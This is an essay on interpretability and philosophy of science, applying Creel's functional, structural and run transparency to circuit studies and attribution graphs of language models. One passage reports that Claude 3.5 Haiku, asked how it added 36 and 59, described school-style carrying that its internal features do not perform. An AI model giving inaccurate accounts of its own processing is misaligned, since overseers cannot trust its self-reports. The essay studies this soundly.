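# Transparency and Understanding in Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks

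## Circuits, attribution graphs and the opacity of neural networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets through many small adjustments. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight. They could also follow the arithmetic from a prompt to the answer, since most of it is multiplication and addition. But nobody can tell from the printout why the network gave this answer and not another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain what networks do, traces the problem to the fact that engineers specify the learning procedure but not what the network learns.

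Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out what the network has learned. The typical result is a circuit, which is a set of components inside the network, with their connections, that researchers say produces a given behaviour. Whether having a circuit amounts to understanding the network depends on what understanding is, which is a philosophical question, and on what the components are and how researchers find them.

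### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running list, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is to come next.

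A layer consists of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of proportions that determines how much the head takes from that position and each earlier one. A separate group of weights determines what the head writes into the residual stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes to the stream in proportion to the result.

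An activation is the value that a neuron or other unit takes on a particular input. After training, the weights stay the same across prompts, while the activations change with every token. So someone who had memorized every weight would not yet know which parts of the network matter for a given answer.

### From neurons to features

Some neurons in a neural network respond to more than one kind of thing. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Early work on image models found such neurons, the most famous of which responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They make it harder to explain a network by what each neuron responds to. If each neuron stood for one thing, an explanation could simply report which neurons were active and how they affected one another.

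The usual explanation is superposition. As *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. If that is right, neurons are the wrong units for an explanation. Researchers therefore train a second model on the activations of the first, to re-express each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. These items are called features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. What a feature stands for is the researchers' interpretation, because training produces units without names. Someone has to name each one afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active.

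In late 2026 several researchers returned to the idea that individual neurons can be interpreted. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model, and blames problems in the model's architecture and weak tools. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are sparsely active and that short descriptions of them predict when they fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron is active on seemingly unrelated prompts, about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts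 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results weaken the original argument for features, but they don't make explanations short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The dispute is about which units to draw circuits with, and Ameisen and colleagues note that most of their method would work with neurons in place of features.

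### A circuit for a whole task

The best-known study of a circuit in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and is tiny by present standards, performs one narrow task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

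A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something similar, using 26 attention heads that they sort into seven classes. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has appeared before, and where. S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads produce the duplication signal by another route. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, and the researchers could only speculate about why. The last class, backup name mover heads, normally does little.

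To find these heads, the team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's activation with its activation on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change affect only the part of the model they were studying, and measured how far the margin between "Mary" and "John" fell. If it fell a lot, they considered the head important. They then repeated the procedure to find which earlier heads influenced that one.

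One test of the resulting explanation replaces the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, so that they no longer carry information about the particular names. The circuit kept 87% of the original margin in this test, but a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about equally well. Surprisingly, when the team disabled all the name mover heads, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A circuit can therefore recover most of a behaviour without including everything the model can use for it.

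Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging removals, they found some that opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original margin. They also say they do not understand what the MLPs contribute.

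Still, the circuit supported a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, but the contrast between the two cases is what one would expect from their account. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare their results with so much earlier work.

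### Tracing a single prompt

The indirect-object circuit describes how a model handles a family of sentences built from 15 templates. Circuit tracing, a method published in March 2025 by Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is for investigating why a model gave a particular answer to a single prompt. For each prompt, it produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced which others and the output, and how strongly. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

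Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that imitates the model's MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, the largest set had 30 million features. Each feature belongs to a layer and computes a weighted sum of the residual stream there. If the sum is below a threshold, the feature stays at zero. Otherwise it takes the value of the sum and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Training reduces the squared difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs and penalises feature activity, so only about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token.

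Cross-layer transcoders let features write to many layers because models often amplify the same concept over several layers in a row. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about capital cities gave a path of seven steps, all of them "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features of the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but its causal structure differs from the original model's.

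The researchers next replace the original network's MLPs with the transcoder, leaving the attention heads unchanged. The result is a replacement model, which is trained to imitate parts of the original network and which researchers study in its place because it is more readable. In tests on a small 18-layer model, however, the replacement gave the same next token as the original only about half the time.

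To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt alone. They run the original network, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep its numbers in range, and hold both fixed. At each layer and position, they also compute the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's approximation, and add it back as an error term. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but even a very bad transcoder would do so once its errors were added back. Ameisen and colleagues note that the match does not guarantee that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

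**Computing the edges.** With attention and scaling held fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear, and a simple product gives its size:

edge weight = activation of the source × connection weight from source to target

The connection weight is the sum of all the direct routes from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. As an example with invented numbers, suppose three active features feed into a "say DA" feature. A "Digital" feature has activation 4 and connection weight 0.5, so its edge is 2. An "Analytics" feature has activation 3 and connection weight 0.4, so its edge is 1.2. A third feature has activation 2 and connection weight −0.6, so its edge is −1.2. The total is 2 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 2. If the target's threshold is 1, it activates with value 2, which is then used as the source activation for its outgoing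 edges. If "Digital" had been inactive, the total would have been 0 and the target would have stayed at zero.

Real sums have many more terms. Some come from the prompt's tokens and others from error terms, which appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The connection weight between two features also depends on the attention patterns, so it can differ from one prompt to another.

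**Pruning and grouping.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. The researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three into a supernode, a group of features treated as one unit because they play the same role on a prompt. In the finished diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to "say DAG". The diagram is easy to follow, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people who did the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found that no method covered all the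 cases they needed.

**Testing by perturbation.** The graph describes the replacement model. To check it against the original network, the researchers change the activity of a supernode there, typically by reversing its sign, and see whether the effects match what they expect from the graph. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA". For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such exact numbers.

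These tests are good evidence that the pathways in a graph matter to the original network, but weaker evidence that the graph has the details right, since the researchers usually perturb several features at once and choose the range of layers in which the effect is greatest. They also keep the attention patterns fixed, so an effect that runs through attention would not show up. This may be why the word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph; the researchers suspect that its main effect is on where the attention heads attend. Circuit tracing analyses the MLPs and takes the attention patterns as given, whereas Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit analysed attention in detail and left the MLPs unexplained.

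Researchers are still refining the method in late 2026. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a transcoder that leaves less of each graph to error terms, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's own interpretability team has moved over the past year from trying to decompose networks fully towards work with nearer-term uses in AI safety and towards other levels of description.

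### Epistemic opacity

Before large language models existed, philosophers of science already had a term, epistemic opacity, for the puzzle of a network that we can read but not understand. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) discusses scientific simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to work through. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

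On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time. How GPT-2 small picks out "Mary" was opaque to everyone in 2021. Today it is less opaque to someone who has worked through the paper by Wang and colleagues, but no less opaque to anyone else. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, is more specific about time, asking whether the person responsible for a decision can survey the steps soon enough for that to be useful. An explanation that takes specialists a month would fail that test for most decisions.

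Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. If the same holds for neural networks, then circuit research can't make them fully transparent to us, however good its methods become.

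Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant, and that his definition runs into trouble however the process is divided. Dividing a computation into a few large steps gives elements that are plausibly relevant, but a scientist may well know them all, in which case the process isn't opaque. Dividing it into single additions and multiplications gives more elements than anyone can know, but it is doubtful that each of them is relevant. Beisbart's examples are climate simulations, but the dilemma largely carries over to neural networks. It is easy to know that a prompt passes through 18 layers, but this explains almost nothing, and a full list of multiplications wouldn't help a reader who found it too long to read through.

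A circuit can be thought of as a proposal about which elements are relevant. Wang and colleagues propose attention heads, and Ameisen and colleagues propose features and the influences between them. If such a proposal is right, a person could know all the relevant elements of a process while knowing almost none of its arithmetic. In circuit tracing, however, the elements of an attribution graph are primarily elements of the replacement model, so knowing them reduces the opacity of the original network only insofar as the two work alike. People can also know different things about a computation, and the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of its realisation in the code, and of a particular run.

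Humphreys was interested in opacity because scientists use simulations to learn about something else, such as the climate. People use neural networks in this way too, and understanding a network is different from understanding the world by means of one. Beisbart's 2025 paper *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers put almost no knowledge of meteorology into them. Beisbart doubts that scientists can understand why the weather occurs if they merely train such a network and read off its predictions. The network would have to contain an explanation of the weather, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who holds that a model need not be simple or transparent for people to understand phenomena with its help.

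Neither position settles whether anyone understands the network. If Sullivan is right, a meteorologist could learn a great deal about storms from a network that nobody understands. A person can also know how a network works without learning anything about its subject matter. For example, someone who reads that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit learns something about Haiku but nothing about arithmetic. Circuit studies are attempts to understand the network and have to be judged as such.

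## Functional, structural and run transparency

Humphreys (2004) argued that where scientists can't eliminate epistemic opacity, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks this gives up too early. She argues that "transparency" covers several kinds of knowledge, and that people can often gain one of them when they can't gain the others.

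Creel opens with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator where software keeps about 100 of every 600 million collisions. Some physicists there call the prospect of using deep learning for this job "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another. They want to explain their results and to catch artifacts, which are behaviours that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Creel focuses on the opacity that skilled people face even with full access, such as a researcher who has all of a network's weights, and sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or a lack of training.

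### The three forms

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system carries out as a whole, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Algorithms are abstract, so programmers can write the same one in many languages and with very different arrangements of parts. Someone can therefore know the algorithm without knowing what the code looks like.

Creel uses climate models as an example of systems without functional transparency. Over the years, scientists add sub-models of oceans, sea ice, clouds and vegetation to an existing core. Where the pieces don't fit together, they write patches called kludges. A kludge makes the model run, but it has no basis in theory, and nobody can say that it represents clouds better or carries out a known statistical method. After enough patching, a model may appear to follow a tidy procedure while computing something else.

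Structural transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm is realised in code. It requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, as well as being able to read it. Creel's example is the Dark Energy Survey, a large astronomical project whose scientists implemented one cosmological model using two standard software packages, CAMB and CLASS, and found coding errors when they compared the results. Creel presents these as errors in the packages that cosmologists had not noticed before. However, the survey's own account, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), describes a comparison of two analysis pipelines the team had built, one of which called CAMB and the other CLASS. It does not place the errors in either package.

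To find out where the two pipelines diverged, the team compared intermediate quantities, such as distances and growth factors, and varied each of 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed. After correcting the coding errors, they still had to check numerical details such as the accuracy of integration. They knew which equations both pipelines were meant to solve, but didn't yet know enough about how the code solved them.

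Run transparency is knowledge of the system as it ran on one occasion, with its actual input data and hardware. Creel's example is the balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can flip a bit in the electronics and corrupt the data even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. *Planck early results. III* (2011) reports a similar problem on the Planck satellite, where the signal in single channels occasionally jumped without any command. Engineers traced the jumps to single bits, presumably flipped by cosmic rays, in a circuit that set the amplification. They counted 38 such events in just over a year.

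The input data can also cause problems. Some courts use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that bias. According to Creel, nobody could discover this bias from the algorithm or the code alone, because it comes from the data collection.

### Why earlier accounts fall short

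Humphreys held that a process is transparent when we can break it into steps that are acceptable both individually and together. He thought a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that the obstacle is the number of steps, not their speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. A large program has so many steps that checking them all might take longer than a human lifetime.

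Creel argues that even someone who lived long enough to check every step might not understand how the steps combine to carry out the algorithm, or how much each contributed to the result. Any program can be decomposed into individual steps, so this kind of decomposition alone can't explain why some programs are transparent and others opaque.

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who wrote about kludges in climate models, proposed a different test: a model is transparent when scientists can tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. Creel answers with a political science model that predicts the party in power will win re-election when the economy is strong. We can attribute the model's success to one factor, but this doesn't explain why the factor matters. I doubt this is the best example, because a variable in a statistical model is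 not a component in the way an ocean sub-model is.

In circuit research, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of one attention head and saw the margin between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" fall. This located a source of the model's success, but they still had to study where the head attended and what it wrote before they could say that it copied names.

The last notion Creel criticizes is simulatability, which is popular in computer science. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. Creel welcomes the time limit but objects that tracing one prediction is not enough. A program may have a very short path for an input that immediately produces an error message, and anyone could trace that path while learning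 almost nothing about the rest of the program. If Lipton means that a person must be able to trace every path, the requirement is more reasonable. But since there are infinitely many possible inputs, meeting it would take a general understanding of how the parts treat inputs, which is structural transparency.

Lipton had noticed a closely related ambiguity. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million end points, but each prediction takes only 20 answers. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two kinds, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a prediction. A person could easily simulate any single prediction of such a tree without ever being able to understand the tree as a whole.

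### Can each form exist without the others?

Creel claims that a person can have any one of the three forms of transparency without the others. Humphreys, as she reads him, thought that decomposing a process would also reveal its algorithm. Computer scientists sometimes make comparable assumptions about Lipton's categories. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, holds that every simulatable model is also decomposable, meaning that each of its parts has its own explanation.

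Functional transparency is easy to find without the other two kinds. A social scientist who fits a straight line with a statistics package may know that the package minimises the sum of squared errors, and know nothing about its code or what the processor did. But this knowledge rests on trust in the documentation. Creel describes ready-made integration functions in Python that accept many types of data and may not treat all of them as the programmer expects. The function then returns a number without an error, but the programmer is wrong about which calculation it performed. So someone can know the algorithm without knowing the structure, but may have to examine the structure to check that knowledge.

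Run transparency is also possible without functional or structural transparency. An engineer could record a prompt, the state of the hardware and every activation in the network as it processes that prompt. The engineer could then say what value any neuron took, but might not know what procedure the network follows or how its weights implement it.

The difficult case is structural transparency without functional transparency. If structural transparency is knowledge of how an algorithm is realised in code, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. Creel rightly points out that decomposing code line by line or function by function often fails to reveal the algorithm, but she also says that this gives only partial structural transparency. On her account, full structural transparency requires a map of how the parts interact to support the algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone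 could draw that map without knowing the algorithm.

An engineer with partial structural knowledge of an old payroll system may know what every module does and which modules call which others, but still be unable to state the rule by which the whole system calculates a pension. I think Creel's claim is right about partial structural knowledge and probably wrong about full structural knowledge.

### The learning algorithm and the learned one

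A neural network involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm that engineers write and the learned algorithm that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. In a footnote, Creel says that functional transparency covers both, and she encourages others to subdivide her categories where this helps.

Distinguishing functional, structural and run transparency helps because the existing vocabulary is confusing. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" only for the learning algorithm. We can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep learning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which takes its categories partly from Lipton, uses the same term for models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be inspected. A deep network is not transparent in Lipton's sense but arguably could be in this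 one, since anyone with the weights can inspect the arithmetic.

Creel thinks this kind of access falls well short of functional transparency. Her point is easiest to see if we start with the perceptron, a very simple network from the 1950s that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or". In a network this simple, anyone who can follow the arithmetic can also see the algorithm.

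This is no longer true in a network with thousands of neurons. Even someone who calculated every neuron's response to an image would not know how much each neuron contributed to the label, or why another network might respond differently. Creel concludes that we don't know how the learned algorithm brings about the result, and therefore lack functional transparency.

The conclusion seems right, but it fits poorly with her treatment of ordinary programs. She treats not knowing how a program's steps interact, or how much each contributes, as a failure of structural transparency, but treats the same ignorance about neurons as a failure of functional transparency. This may be because programmers usually know which algorithm they meant to write, so only its realisation is in doubt, whereas in a trained network both the algorithm and its realisation are unknown.

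A circuit study therefore has to make both functional and structural claims. For example, one functional claim is that GPT-2 small's algorithm finds the name that occurs only once. A structural claim is that particular attention heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, which could be false even if the model does use that algorithm. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that society needs a functional understanding of how trained systems work as a whole, and that researchers should seek it as life scientists do, by uncovering a system's functional organisation. In Creel's terms, this would mean using structural knowledge to gain functional knowledge. That can work, but on her account understanding the parts does not guarantee understanding the whole.

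### Her verdicts on LIME and DeepDream

Creel applies her scheme to two methods for making opaque systems less opaque. One of them is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain a single prediction of any classifier. To explain how a classifier labels a text, LIME creates variants of the text with some of the words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, with a weight for each of a few words. Variants that resemble the original text count for more. With f for the classifier and g for the formula, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum small:

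sum over all variants z of closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

LIME outputs a short list of words and their weights. In one test, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

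Creel discusses a medical case from the same paper, in which a system diagnoses flu and LIME lists sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. She presents all three as grounds for the diagnosis, but in the original the absence of fatigue counts against it. She concludes that LIME gives a type of functional transparency, because it picks out the parts of the algorithm that mattered to this decision. It gives no structural or run transparency.

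This doesn't fit her definition well. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so two classifiers with different algorithms would get the same list if they gave the same answers for the variants. We therefore can't learn from the list which algorithm a classifier carries out, and functional transparency is supposed to be knowledge of that algorithm. Creel herself says that the original system never builds a linear model, and she calls LIME's explanation "ersatz".

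LIME also describes the classifier only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a formula may be faithful there but not elsewhere, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that most available methods yield explanations that are at best reliable locally and misleading globally. Creel refuses to let one traceable path stand in for a whole model, and should be equally wary of letting the classifier's behaviour near one input do so.

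In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends LIME against the objection that it merely rationalises a decision, since it computes a very different algorithm from the classifier's and sometimes makes different predictions. He argues that scientists routinely gain understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, and that LIME's formulas can work in the same way. This may well show that LIME helps people understand a classifier, but it doesn't justify Creel's classification, because a person could gain that understanding and still not know the classifier's algorithm.

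Creel's other example is DeepDream, a technique for producing pictures of what a network responds to. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) start with an image of random noise and change it little by little until the network classifies it as, say, a banana, while keeping the image's statistics close to those of natural photographs. When they did this for dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms attached to them. They suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel says that this increased run transparency because it revealed features of the training data that had led to an unwanted result.

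Her definition, however, concerns a particular run, with the data and hardware actually used, and the dumbbell pictures don't explain how the network handled any particular photograph. The verdict is easier to defend if the run is the training run, since the arms are evidence about the training images. But that evidence is indirect, and Mordvintsev and colleagues qualify their point about the missing images with a "maybe".

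The pictures give more direct evidence of what the trained network responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later article on such techniques, describes their purpose similarly, and Creel also says that they support a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses. That sounds like partial functional transparency. The two labels might almost fit better if they were swapped, since LIME deals with a single decision and DeepDream with the network as a whole. But LIME reveals nothing about what happened inside the system during that decision, so "run transparency" would also overstate what it provides. LIME shows which changes to the input would change the output, and Creel's scheme has no obvious place for that kind of knowledge.

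### Rival taxonomies

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object that Creel's categories are not detailed enough and cover only a system's inner structure and functioning. They treat the training data, the training procedure and the learned model as separate things, any of which may be opaque. This makes the distinction between learning and learned algorithms part of the taxonomy rather than a footnote, and it allows the dumbbell case to be classified as a discovery about the training data.

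For the procedure and the model, they replace Creel's three levels with five, which run from a general specification of a system's functions, through its design, algorithms and programs, to physical execution. The finer division would separate knowing what a system computes from knowing the steps it uses to compute it, which functional transparency tends to combine.

Facchini and Termine also describe link opacity, which arises when scientists can learn too little from a system about the phenomenon they are using it to study. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a small decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, because neither reveals the biological mechanism. Creel could fairly reply that her scheme is about understanding the system, not using it to understand the world.

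In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) classify opacity by its causes and list eight. Creel sets aside several of these, such as deliberate concealment and missing skills. Others, including sheer complexity and foreign representation, apply even to experts with full access. Foreign representation occurs when a system stores information in a form unfamiliar to humans or responds to patterns that mean nothing to us. If a network has a familiar concept in an unfamiliar format, researchers can try to translate it, but if the concept itself is foreign, they may have to invent a new word or accept an approximation. Creel's categories identify which knowledge is missing, and this list helps explain why it is missing.

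Both questions leave open who lacks the knowledge. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat opacity as a property of a system and sometimes as a relation between a system and a person. Greif, like Humphreys, favours the relational view, partly because what counts as a relevant element depends on a person's interests. Mann and colleagues allow for both. They hold that a deep network is objectively more opaque than a set of hand-written rules, but that the same system can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a layperson.

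Creel defines her three forms as kinds of knowledge, which suggests that transparency is a relation between a program and a person, but she often writes as though programs were or weren't transparent in themselves. This does little harm when she is discussing skilled creators and users, but it matters a good deal for other people. Mann and colleagues mention COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many businesses still depend on, although the last generation of programmers who know it well is retiring. As these programmers leave, their companies lose structural transparency even though the code hasn't changed.

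## The transparency that a single attribution graph provides

Creel wrote several years before circuit tracing existed, so her paper has no verdict on it. The simplest way to apply her scheme is an argument with three premises:

1. An attribution graph describes one computation, on one prompt.
2. Knowledge of one computation, or run, is run transparency.
3. Knowledge of one run does not reveal the algorithm that a system carries out in general.

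It follows that an attribution graph gives run transparency but does not reveal the network's algorithm. Someone who studied the graph for one answer would know how the network reached that answer, but not how it would handle a different prompt. I think this conclusion is roughly right, though each premise needs some correction.

The first premise has good support. Researchers build a graph from a corrected replacement model whose attention patterns and error terms come from a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, calls this model "local" for that reason. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the local model behaves identically to the original model only on that prompt.

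Still, some of what a graph contains is not specific to its prompt. An earlier study, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), found that transcoder circuits split neatly into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. The features are the same on every prompt, and so are the weights they use to read from and write to the residual stream. The features' labels also depend on other prompts, since nobody could tell from one addition problem that a feature stands for numbers ending in 6.

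The second premise overstates what a graph shows. Creel's run transparency covers the hardware and the input data. A graph includes the prompt's tokens but nothing about the hardware. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit during the run, the effect would at best appear as part of an error node, where nobody could distinguish it from the transcoder's usual inaccuracy. A graph also doesn't show where the data came from. For a network that scores defendants, a graph might show that earlier arrests raised the score, but not that the police made those arrests unfairly.

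Researchers also usually compute a graph by running the prompt through the network themselves. The graph therefore describes what the network does whenever it receives that prompt, rather than what happened in one particular run. This makes the graph slightly more general than run transparency requires, although it is also much less complete.

### Adding 36 and 59

The third premise is easiest to test on addition, where researchers can check a feature against every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it produced the answer, 95. For each feature active on the equals sign, they drew an operand plot, a grid with one cell for each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each cell shows how active the feature is on that sum. A feature for the approximate size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for the last digits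 appears as a regular pattern of dots.

One path in the graph computes the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature that responds when the prompt contains one of each. The researchers call this a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activates features for a sum ending in 5.

Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. In the least precise path, features for "add something near 57" feed into a lookup table feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That lookup feature activates a feature for a sum near 92.

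Both results are needed to determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92. In the graph, both kinds of path feed into features for a sum ending in 95, and these features promote the output.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method people learn at school, saying that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for 95 in that conversation had the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, and those features do not work by carrying.

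One run can therefore be evidence about the algorithm. If Haiku always added by carrying, it should have done so here, where the last digits add up to 15. The graph is evidence against that hypothesis if the replacement model is faithful on this point, as the perturbation experiments suggest. But the graph can't establish the alternative, because it doesn't rule out that Haiku memorised 47+28 as a whole.

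### The weights behind all 10,000 sums

To test whether the pattern was general, Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that do not depend on the prompt. Each feature writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction at each layer, and each later feature reads from it in a fixed direction. The virtual weight between two features is the overlap between what one writes and what the other reads. It is the part of an edge's connection weight that does not pass through attention, so it is the same on every prompt.

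The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense. Features for the numbers being added feed into lookup table features, which feed into features for properties of the sum. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the 6 + 9 feature and from features for 7 + 8. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

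The lookup step also has a mathematical explanation. Before its threshold, a feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its value for a + b is one number depending on a plus another depending on b. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" received input directly from features for the two numbers. Its values for 1+4 and 2+3 would have the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step. This explanation applies to any pair of numbers, and nobody could work it out from a single graph.

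There is a good case that this is functional transparency for a narrow domain. Creel's worry about infinitely many possible inputs does not arise, because there are only 10,000 and the operand plots cover all of them. The virtual weights show how the parts combine, which a list of runs would not. Someone who knows all this can state a rule: estimate the sum, look up its last digit, and give the number that fits both. They seem to know an algorithm through knowing its parts.

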